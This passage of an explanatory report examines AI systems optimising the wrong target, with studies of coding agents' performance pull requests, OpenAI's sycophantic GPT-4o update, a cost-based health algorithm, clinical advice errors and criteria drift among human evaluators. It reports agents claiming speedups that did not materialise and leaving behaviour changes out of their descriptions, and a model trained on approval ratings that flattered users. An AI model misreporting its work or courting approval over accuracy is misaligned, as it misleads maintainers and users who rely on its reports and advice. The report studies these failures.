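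The researchers took 30 merged fixes and rebuilt each project as it was before and after the change. They ran the same operation 12 times on each version at each of three workload sizes, and judged each fix by the results at the largest size. They counted a fix as effective if it lowered the median measurement by at least 5%, the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, and the result was consistent with any figure the agent had claimed.

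Only 18 of the 30 fixes delivered the speedup the agent had claimed. Three made the software faster but by less than claimed, six made no real difference, and three made it slower. Some fixes' effects depended on the workload. A new search method in the Java project java-util was 9% slower than the old one on the four items in its own test, but 4.8 times faster on 600 items.

Qi and colleagues also generated tests for the changed lines and ran them on both versions. In 14 of the 30 fixes, the new code behaved differently in a way the description did not mention. In ten of these, the function now failed or returned a different result on inputs it was supposed to handle. One of the ten changed a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, so that it let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active. The java-util search could miss an item if the program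 had added items in descending order, and the project later repaired this fault.

The tests that came with the fixes would have revealed little of this. The tests for 28 of the 30 fixes could run on the old code, and for 17 of those fixes they passed there too, so they would have passed whether or not the agent had improved anything. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code because it was too slow.

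The researchers chose fixes that they could run in isolation, which favoured small fixes whose benefits disappear easily. The share that failed to improve performance may therefore be lower among merged performance fixes in general. This selection explains the unannounced changes in behaviour less well, since small fixes should be the easiest to check.

### How closely maintainers looked

Some of these fixes received hardly any scrutiny. People who use Codex, Cursor or Claude Code typically open the agent's pull request from their own account and merge it themselves. Qi and colleagues found 306 fixes merged this way, 209 of them within an hour. No person had commented on 97% of those quick merges.

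One of them was in wavesurfer.js, a library that draws sound waves. Codex wrote a cache so that zooming in would not repeat a slow calculation, and the project's owner merged the 19-line change four minutes later. The new code checks whether it has already processed the current audio but never records that it has, so it repeats the calculation every time it draws from decoded audio. The owner's quick approval shows only that the change looked reasonable.

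Maintainers might still tend to reject the worst fixes. Qi and colleagues re-ran 23 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measured gain, and reproduced the gain in only six. They do not compare these fixes with the merged ones, because they chose the rejected fixes differently, ran fewer repetitions and used a different standard of success.

The reasons for rejection are often impossible to recover. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason in 61% of the 480 rejected performance fixes, while Alam and colleagues put only 4.0% of their sample under "no explanation". The two studies used different samples and methods. Alam and colleagues also used linked issues and the history of each pull request, and had separate categories for inactivity and missing reviews, so they could often assign a reason when nobody had written one down.

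The best predictors of whether a fix was merged had little to do with what it contained. Projects that had merged few of their earlier pull requests from agents accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged nearly all of them accepted 84%. Having tests made no detectable difference. However, merged fixes tended to delete a larger share of the lines they changed. Maintainers may prefer changes that simplify code, although the study cannot show that this preference caused the merges.

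Two proposals in the crewAI project came close to a natural experiment. Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to its description, duplicated information in a prompt. No one approved the change, and Devin closed it for inactivity eight days later. Four weeks after that, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

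METR's blind review partly protects against this influence of authorship, and it requires maintainers to decide on every patch. But those decisions were hypothetical and about old issues, and the maintainers would not have to work with the code afterwards. Repository records capture decisions with real consequences, but those decisions also reflect everything else that affects a busy project.

Even when agents are compared with people in the same projects, the result depends on which decisions are counted. In five projects that Qi and colleagues examined, 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's were merged. Much of this gap came from people merging their own work without anyone else's approval. If only merges by someone other than the author are counted, the rates are 39% for agents and 35% for people. Reviewers approved 53% of people's pull requests and 35% of agents', but approved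 pull requests were about equally likely to be merged whoever wrote them.

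## Case reports from outside software

Few fields outside software have anything like a test suite, so the evidence there comes largely from case reports, which are detailed accounts of what happened to one system. A good case report can show how a failure happened and establish the order of events, such as whether anyone had doubts before a launch. It can't show how often such failures happen, because people mostly write up failures that somebody noticed and thought serious.

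### A chatbot that agreed too much

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

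OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a rating records how a person feels about one reply just after reading it. Someone who plans to quit their job tomorrow may enjoy hearing that the plan is brave, and think differently a month later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes OpenAI's goal as helping users "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities", which sometimes means telling them they are wrong.

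OpenAI believes that its main reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the update's changes together weakened that signal's influence. The failure therefore seems to have come more from wrong weights in the metric than from a missing quality, though in theory either can do serious damage.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model through sets of test questions, checked its safety and had its own experts talk to it. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users to see how they reacted. The model generally did well on the test questions, and the users seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, discourages it. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the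 update despite their unease because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. The new reward signal had trained the model to win the same kind of approval, so a model that had learned to flatter would probably do well on both the reward signal and the test. Coding agents have a similar problem when they base their code and their tests on the same misunderstanding.

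OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) linked the withdrawal to users' complaints.

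Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B results look good. In its earlier statement, it had promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in how it uses feedback. Both statements came within days of the withdrawal, too early to show whether the changes worked.

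Nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the failure as an honest mistake that it could fix. Outsiders cannot inspect its reward signals or test results. Some parts are more credible because they embarrass the company, particularly the admission that it launched the update despite its testers' doubts. OpenAI's first statement left out that admission, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called the statement "relatively thin".

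The order of events is better established than the cause. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and said that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the signal's role directly. The newsletter item *The User Is Always… a Genius!* presented the cause as overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which is more definite than OpenAI's account.

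### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

An older case has much stronger evidence about the cause, because outside researchers had the data to test it. Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use algorithms to help choose who gets them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

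Cost is a sensible stand-in for medical need because sicker patients cost more on average, insurers already record the figures, and health systems wanted the programs partly to save money. However, cost omits any need that never leads to spending. A patient who has no transport to a clinic, or who distrusts doctors, can be very ill and cost little.

Obermeyer and colleagues examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

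Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile of risk, where the hospital automatically selected people for its program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. This happened because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. An algorithm that forecasts cost correctly will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are, and making the forecast more accurate would not help.

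To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows the size of the disparity, but a new algorithm might not achieve it, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

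A second experiment better shows what a different target could achieve. The researchers trained three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each ranked highest.

| What the algorithm predicts | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
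| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but that group then accounted for less of the spending. The best target depends on the health system's goal for the program. If the goal is mainly to prevent expensive emergencies, avoidable cost may be a better target than illness or total cost.

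The hospital asked doctors to consider every patient above the 55th percentile and gave them information from the patient's records. That gave them a chance to correct some of the error, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

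The usual checks on such algorithms would not have revealed the problem either. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the developers may not have realised how unequal access would affect a cost-based target, and that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of treatment. This is plausible, but it was inferred after the event and not drawn from interviews.

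The same article cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer partly addressed this limitation by repeating the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This is good evidence, because a developer has little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product. Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the company until they had finished their own analysis, and took no money from it. When the researchers and the company changed the algorithm's target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. That figure deserves a little more caution, because the two sides were by then working together.

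In 2019 the improved version was still planned for a future release. Since then, checking the choice of target has become a recognised step. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses this case as its example of a biased proxy and includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes. Measuring the problem routinely is harder. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that researchers had published several checklists but had not agreed on a quantitative method for checking algorithms already in use.

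### Advice that fits the guideline but not the patient

Language models now give medical advice directly, and that advice can be right in general but wrong for the person or the place. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) calls such mistakes *contextual errors*, meaning outputs that look plausible but miss critical information about the patient or the situation. Good examination results are only limited evidence that a model will avoid them. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes research in which models did worse once they had to ask follow-up questions, work with incomplete information or revise a decision when new details emerged.

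*Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* (Lu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes an intensive care system that helps choose whether to support a patient's breathing with a high flow of oxygen through the nose or with noninvasive ventilation, which usually pushes air in through a mask. One model predicts which is more likely to keep the patient off an invasive ventilator. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reads the patient's notes, checks the prediction against published guidelines and makes the final recommendation. The stated metric was agreement with the guidelines, while the goal was to choose the right treatment for that patient.

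Three critical-care physicians reviewed 20 cases from past records. In 19, the model's recommendation followed the guidelines, but overall the physicians agreed with only 13. In some cases the model did not recognise that a patient's condition, such as right-sided heart failure, vomiting blood or confusion, could make noninvasive ventilation unsafe. The physicians judged that errors in two cases could have led to severe harm or death.

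The model's instructions put little emphasis on such dangers. Lu and colleagues say they chose this deliberately, because many of the dangers have to be checked at the bedside and are not readily available in the electronic record. They plan to have clinicians go through a list of dangers when using the system. As with the billing module in the caching example, the model lacked a fact that would have changed the answer, and following the guidelines more closely would not have supplied it.

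In several of the seven disagreements either treatment was acceptable, so not all of them were mistakes by the model. The three physicians also differed among themselves, agreeing with 17, 14 and 15 of the recommendations. Lu and colleagues chose cases that would challenge the system, so its rate of disagreement in ordinary use could be much lower. They also built the system, so they have some interest in the result, although the gap between 19 and 13 does not make the system look good. The model was already old when the study appeared.

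An AI model used in Kenyan clinics sometimes lacked information about local conditions. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 clinics where staff could click a button in the patient's record to get advice from GPT-4o. Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. They judged that 99% of the responses followed local guidelines, but that 7.8% contained a recommendation that could cause harm. The model sometimes suggested tests the clinics could not perform or drugs not on local lists. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where somewhat lower readings are normal.

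Agweyu and colleagues write that inappropriate advice was often poorly suited to Kenyan primary care, but their counts give this only limited support. Of the 115 potentially harmful responses, the reviewers labelled just three as unsuited to the culture or context. Far more recommended the wrong medication (54) or overlooked an important possible diagnosis (37). Some of the medication errors may have involved drugs that the clinics could not get, but many of the 115 were probably plain mistakes. The ratings are also uncertain, because when the researchers re-examined the 37 responses with major safety concerns, many turned out to be matters of judgement.

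The clinicians adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations at least in part, though follow-up found no patient who was harmed as a result. In 118 consultations, the advice fully or partly removed a risk present in the clinician's own notes. Staff of the company that runs the clinics co-wrote the study. It had no comparison group, so it cannot establish whether patients were better off overall.

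Models can take local conditions into account when they have the relevant facts. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* compared how models and Kenyan clinicians responded to written cases from local primary care. Reviewers rated OpenAI's o3 at 4.86 for its attention to regional, cultural and resource-specific factors, and the clinicians at 4.33. But a written case has to include whatever a reader needs to answer it, while notes from a working clinic may leave out facts that local staff already know. A clinician in Nairobi, for example, would have little reason to record the altitude.

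## Studies of people: why the goal is often stated only after a wrong answer

A Nairobi clinician who leaves the altitude out of a patient's notes could supply it at once if asked, and the developer in the caching example might have ruled out hour-old figures just as easily. But people also object to faults they could not have described beforehand, and to things they had no view on until they saw them. In several small studies, people setting criteria for AI outputs often came up with new ones once they started looking at the outputs, though it is harder to establish why.

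### Four explanations

The developer may have thought the requirement too obvious to mention. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people expect each other to give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires and no more. Someone who asks for a faster report doesn't add that the invoices must stay correct, because any colleague would assume it. Saying so could even mislead a colleague, who might wonder what special risk the developer had in mind.

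Or the developer may have known the standard but been unable to put it into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise one face among a thousand but not say how. Likewise, an experienced programmer may see immediately that the caching code is tangled but struggle to write a rule that would have prevented it.

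Alternatively, the developer may have had no preference about the age of the figures until the new report appeared. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed evidence that preferences can form this late in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In a series of experiments, people compared a bet that offered a good chance of a small prize with one that offered a poor chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. People with a settled preference should have favored the same bet both times. Slovic concluded that people often work out what they prefer while they are answering, so how they are asked affects their answer.

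Finally, the developer may have changed their mind. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) describes how attempting a solution can cause this. It calls problems such as urban poverty "wicked" because nobody can define them completely in advance, and each proposed solution changes the planner's understanding of the problem. A developer might honestly say that hour-old figures are fine, then see the new report in use and realise how many sales arrive in an hour. Rittel and Webber were writing about social policy, where a failed attempt can do lasting harm. A developer can usually undo a bad change, so learning from one does much less harm.

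A late objection fits all four explanations, but they differ in what else they predict:

| Why the criterion came late | If someone asks about it beforehand | If the person sees a different set of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Too obvious to say | The person answers at once | The answer stays the same |
| Known tacitly | The person cannot state a rule but judges examples consistently | The person notices different faults but judges any given output in the same way |
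| Formed on seeing the output | The person guesses, or the answer depends on the wording | The person may judge the same output differently |
| Changed mind | The person gives the old answer and acts on it | The change depends on what the outputs teach them |

### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

The term *criteria drift* comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). Its nine participants had built products with language models and were recruited through a Twitter post seeking people interested in checking automated evaluators. They had up to 40 minutes to write automatic checks for GPT-3.5-Turbo's work on 100 tweets. The model had to name up to three well-known people or things in each tweet, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags.

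They used a tool called EvalGen. A second model, GPT-4, reads the task instructions and suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as code and some as instructions for a language model that grades the outputs. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, the tool keeps the check that best matches the user's marks.

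Shankar and colleagues observed two kinds of drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. With so few people, the share in a larger group could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 85%. People who answer a post about unreliable evaluators may also be unusually reflective about their standards.

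The clearest example of reinterpretation is a rule that the extracted items should be proper nouns. Two participants began by marking an output as bad if even one item broke this rule. If the model had extracted "Nike", "Serena Williams" and "sneakers" from a tweet, for example, "sneakers" would have made the whole output bad. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both participants wanted to require only that *most* of the items be proper nouns, which would let the same output pass.

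The participants applied the rule strictly at first, so they had not just worded it loosely. They may have changed their minds after realising that one stray common noun does little harm, or they may have lowered their standard because the model kept failing it. Shankar and colleagues write that participants reinterpreted criteria to better fit the model's behaviour, which fits the second explanation better. In that case, the new rule reflects what GPT-3.5-Turbo could do more than what anyone wanted from the tweets.

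All the participants had a criterion against hashtags, but they meant different things by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant did not want Nike extracted, while another wanted "Nike" extracted without the symbol. The tool gave both of them the same check, which looked for the symbol in the output, so it suited only the second. The first participant stated the rule more precisely only after grading several outputs. Another participant, who was unsure whether to accept names taken from hashtags, said "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Shankar and colleagues attribute some of these mismatches to tacit criteria, though a direct question about "#Nike" might also have clarified what each participant wanted.

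Both kinds of drift arose because people needed criteria to grade outputs but had to grade outputs to find their criteria. One participant who graded first discovered rules that were missing from the instructions. Another, who had started with criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

The circularity also damages the metric. One participant twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, only to be consistent with earlier marks. The tool chose its checks partly based on those marks, so a standard the participant had dropped could still affect the automatic evaluation. When Shankar and colleagues asked participants whether the finished checks matched their grades, the ratings ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

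Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would help, and compare the process to teachers revising a marking scheme as they see new mistakes, or courts never finishing a definition of obscenity. This is plausible for open-ended work, but one short session per person cannot show whether criteria eventually settle. The task may also exaggerate the drift, because most participants kept the researchers' instructions. They were setting standards for somebody else's project, so they had less reason than usual to have a view beforehand.

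Some criteria emerged without a wrong answer to prompt them. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that the criteria GPT-4 suggested matched what they wanted, and one said the list cured a kind of writer's block. They had already glanced through the outputs, which may have influenced their reactions, but the result suggests that people can recognise some of their criteria in a list even when they would not have thought of them unprompted.

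### Dietitians and teachers before and after

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, separated the two steps more carefully. Their participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay users who had received nutrition advice or tutoring. Each participant worked through three requests, such as one for dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease. For each request, they spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer, then read three answers from different language models and spent about fifteen minutes refining their criteria or adding new ones.

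The experts stated a lot of professional knowledge before they saw any answers. Dietitians set limits for added sugar and minimums for fibre, and teachers specified which solution methods a hint should mention. After reading the answers, they tended more to add criteria about presentation. The dietitians at first wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but later added an average of 4.2 each. No expert in either field mentioned visual formatting at first, but the dietitians later added an average of 1.4 criteria about it and the teachers 1.8.

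The experts could probably have named these qualities if asked, since lay users wrote an average of 1.8 formatting criteria for nutrition and 1.0 for mathematics before seeing any answers. The experts may have taken a readable layout for granted, as Grice's account would predict, or they may not have thought about layout until a badly organised answer annoyed them.

They also continued to add criteria about content. One dietitian read an answer that recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, and added a rule against both. The dietitian probably held this view before reading the answer. A professional can know that many diets are unsuitable without being able to list in advance every one that a model might suggest. A wrong answer then gives them a specific example to which they can apply a standard they have long held.

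Other new criteria matched the answers suspiciously closely. After reading an answer that began by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice, a dietitian added that an answer should say this "right away". Experts and lay users both wrote criteria favoring features they had just seen, such as bullet points and encouraging language. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this was real criteria drift or something closer to overfitting, the error in machine learning where a model fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones.

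They also gave the same two steps to five language models. After seeing the answers, the models wrote criteria that mostly described what the answers contained. One required an answer to identify the high sugar content of a particular brand of cereal, which is useless for judging advice about anything else. The models had no personal or professional stake in the advice, so their later criteria are hardly evidence of an unspoken goal. When people write similar criteria after reading the same answers, the resemblance between the criteria and the answers is not evidence of an unspoken goal either.

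However, people often objected to something missing or wrong, which the models rarely did. For example, one lay user asked for a calorie threshold, and another for information about maintenance calories. A criterion about an omission is harder to explain as a repetition of what the answer said, because the person has to compare the answer with an outside expectation. This suggests that some of the late criteria came from a goal, or at least knowledge, that the person already had.

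The study had no group that took a second turn without seeing any answers, so some of the new criteria may have come from the extra fifteen minutes or from the request to add more. The second count includes only new or revised criteria, so a lower count for a topic doesn't mean that people had stopped caring about it. The dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking follow-up questions before seeing the answers and 0.6 afterwards, but they had already covered the topic in the first turn.

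### Revising criteria to satisfy an AI judge

People also revise criteria for reasons that have little to do with their goals. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) recorded each change that 15 practitioners at one company made while writing criteria for an AI judge. The practitioners evaluated summaries of a news article, invitations to an office party, and answers to questions about company policy. They did each kind of task twice, once with the judge rating every output against a set of options and once with it comparing outputs in pairs. They could change the criteria and run the judge again until they were satisfied.

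When the judge rated outputs one at a time, 37% of the changes made a criterion more specific. For instance, a participant who had written that the invitation should be inclusive added that it should use words such as "holiday" and "festive". The next most common change, at 18%, was to switch to a different AI judge, which leaves the criterion unchanged. In other changes, participants reworded a question, removed an option from a scale or told the judge to consider each summary separately.

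These revisions show people trying to communicate with a machine as well as working out what they want. The participant who added "festive" may have had that kind of wording in mind from the start and learned only that it had to be spelled out for the judge. The record is also small. Fifteen people did six tasks each, 90 in total, and ran the judge 131 times, which leaves 41 repeat runs.

Some of the changes clearly reflected the sample. Ashktorab and colleagues found that participants tended to make their criteria so specific that they worked for the summaries of one article and would fail for any other. For an article about the sale of a dress from *Gone with the Wind*, one participant's criterion required a description of the dress with its price and date. That is far too narrow as a statement of what makes a good summary, though it may be perfectly sensible as a note on what this summary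 should include.

Participants could enter the result they expected for each output before running the judge. Some later changed these expected results to match the judge's, often because its explanations persuaded them. One said the judge had applied their own criterion more accurately than they had and had helped them find gaps in a quick assessment. That may be a real correction, but it also means that agreement between a person and an AI judge can rise because the person changed their verdict. A developer who reported only the final agreement would make the judge look better than it was.

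The participants began with very different ideas of what made an invitation inclusive. Some thought it should mention many cultures' holidays, others thought it should mention none, and one wanted gifts to stay within a $40 budget. Seeing more invitations would not necessarily lead them to agree, because they disagreed about what "inclusive" meant.

### New facts and noisy ratings

A person can revise a judgement without changing their goal. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate a chatbot's answers during two weeks of ordinary use. A browser extension asked for a rating after a conversation on a topic such as shopping, travel or homework. If the person later opened an email with similar content, the extension showed them the conversation again and asked for a new rating. The study collected 71 pairs of ratings, an average of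 44 hours apart.

Participants changed their rating of how much they trusted an answer in 40 of the 71 pairs, and lowered it in 32 of those. Of the five qualities tested, only trust had a p-value below 0.05. Its p-value was 0.045, which is weak evidence when a study tests five qualities on eight people.

The interviews are more informative. One participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and repeated it confidently to colleagues, until one of them explained that the policy had been repealed. This new information sharply lowered the participant's opinion of the answer, but the participant had wanted an accurate description all along. Similarly, a developer who praises the faster report on Monday and complains about stale invoices on Friday may have had the same goal on both days.

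Another participant described something closer to a new standard. The repeated survey questions made this person more aware that the chatbot tended to be too affirming, and more sceptical of its praise. Evaluating the chatbot seems to have changed the person's criterion, much as grading did for the developers with the tweets. True reversals of a goal may be less common. Baumann and colleagues classified few coding sessions as ones in which the user changed the goal partway through.

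Ratings can also change when the facts and the criteria stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Most of the ideas came from an AI system, but each researcher also scored one human-written idea both times, without being told they would see it again.

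The two scores for the repeated idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues calculated that one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 to be confident that their opinion had changed. The scores rose by 0.44 points on average, which could be chance. Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity, and found no significant change.

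Zhang and colleagues describe this as drift in scientific judgement, but random variation fits the results at least as well, since they found no clear change in the average score or the weights. Either way, people with stable priorities can score the same thing quite differently on two occasions. Some of the changes of mind in the other studies may have been noise of this kind, and none of those studies repeated items, which would have revealed it.

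### Separating a prior goal from the influence of the sample

Criteria drift may show people discovering their goals. The most serious alternative explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency of a judgement to stay close to whatever the person has just seen. On this reading, the developers accepted "most" because they had seen many outputs with a stray common noun, and would have insisted on "all" if the model had performed better. Everyone in the study by Szymanski and colleagues read the same three answers to each request, so the study cannot show whether different answers would have led to different standards.

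An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to grade different samples. In the tweet task, one group could grade outputs in which nearly every item is a proper noun, and another could grade outputs that often include one stray word. Both groups would then grade the same set of new outputs. If people were already willing to accept an occasional stray word, both groups should pass new outputs that contain one about equally often. If the first sample anchored them, the group that saw more stray words should be more lenient.

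The study would need to compare the grades each group gave to identical outputs, which should differ only if the samples had affected people's standards. The criteria each group wrote down would differ either way, because people who had never seen a stray word would have no reason to mention one, even if they had a firm view about it.

The experiment would need two further controls. Some outputs should appear twice, as Zhang and colleagues did in their study, to measure how much people disagree with themselves. A third group should write criteria twice without seeing any outputs in between, to measure the effect of extra time. Asking some people specific questions beforehand, such as whether one stray word matters, would identify criteria they already held but had not stated.

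A difference between the groups would not prove that the new standards were mistakes, because Slovic's account also predicts that preferences depend on the examples people see. To check whether the standards last, the researchers could return a week later and show each group the other group's outputs. If a person's standard changed again, it would reflect the latest sample they had seen, but if it stayed the same, it would look more like a preference they had formed and kept.

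The existing studies are too small to support this kind of comparison. The four in which people revised criteria or ratings for AI outputs had 9, 20, 15 and 8 participants, and the study with 63 participants was not designed to find new criteria. Their designers mostly wanted to observe how people work, which small groups allow, rather than estimate how often each explanation applies.

The studies lead to conflicting advice. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs, so that the outputs don't narrow their thinking. Some of the developers in the tweet study wished they had looked at outputs first. A team can do both if it keeps the original list and marks which criteria came later. It can then test the later criteria on another model's outputs before building them into a metric, since a criterion that suits only the first model's typical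 outputs will probably fail there.

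## Experiments on inferring or asking for the goal beforehand

If the developer in the caching example had wanted current figures, the agent could have avoided the stale invoices by guessing this or by asking. Researchers have tested how often language models succeed at each. Asking helps a great deal when someone has the answer ready, but agents still fail to ask many important questions.

### Requirements left out of the prompt

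Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how well models meet requirements that their prompts don't state. They chose three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and collected 20 plausible requirements for each, such as warning travellers about the weather. The requirements came from published prompts, a model's list of possible failures, and errors in other models' outputs. They included a requirement only if at least one of three human annotators considered it important. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, and automatic checks measured how often the outputs met each one, stated or not.

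On average, the models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when it was left out. But in 41.1% of cases, a model still met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for those that apply under particular conditions, such as the weather warning. The need for current figures in the caching example is also conditional, because it matters only if another module uses the report.

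A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may not keep doing so. Success on requirements left out of the prompt varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as success on stated ones. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A developer who tries a prompt once and likes the result therefore can't be confident that the next version of the model will do the same.

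Listing every requirement in a prompt does not ensure that a model will meet them all. The models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time, but when a prompt listed 19, GPT-4o met them at an average rate of only 85.0%, and the smaller Llama 3.3 at 79.7%. If each of the 19 had an independent 85% chance of being met, a response would meet all of them only about 5% of the time. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but the models also missed ones with no obvious conflict, such as using analogies and examples.

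Yang and colleagues got better results by searching for the requirements worth stating and leaving out those the model met by default. This raised Llama 3.3's average by 3.8 percentage points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. But the search needs an automatic check for every requirement, so the developer still has to know the whole list. Newer models probably follow long lists better than the ones they tested.

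### Letting the agent ask

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs from Upwork. Each client had paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a client simulated by the model GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the complete requirements. Another copy of that model checks every reply for accuracy before the agent receives it. The agent can ask any number of questions, but must then build the software without further help. It passes only if the software passes every acceptance test.

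The researchers ran two models on the same tasks with different amounts of information:

| Model | No questions allowed | Questions allowed | Complete requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking the client questions closed 62% of the gap to complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. However, some of this gain may come from learning technical details rather than the client's wishes. The tests can run only if the software starts in the expected way and accepts the expected inputs, and agents had to learn these details from the client or the supplied files. An agent that understood the business but used the wrong file format would probably have failed. Building the software was also hard, since more than a quarter of all attempts failed even with complete requirements. The best of the nine models tested,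 GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks when it could ask questions.

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) used much smaller tasks and measured how efficiently agents ask clarifying questions. They took 750 short programming problems and made three ambiguous versions of each by removing the goal, removing a technical condition or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A fixed script played the user and answered questions about whatever was missing.

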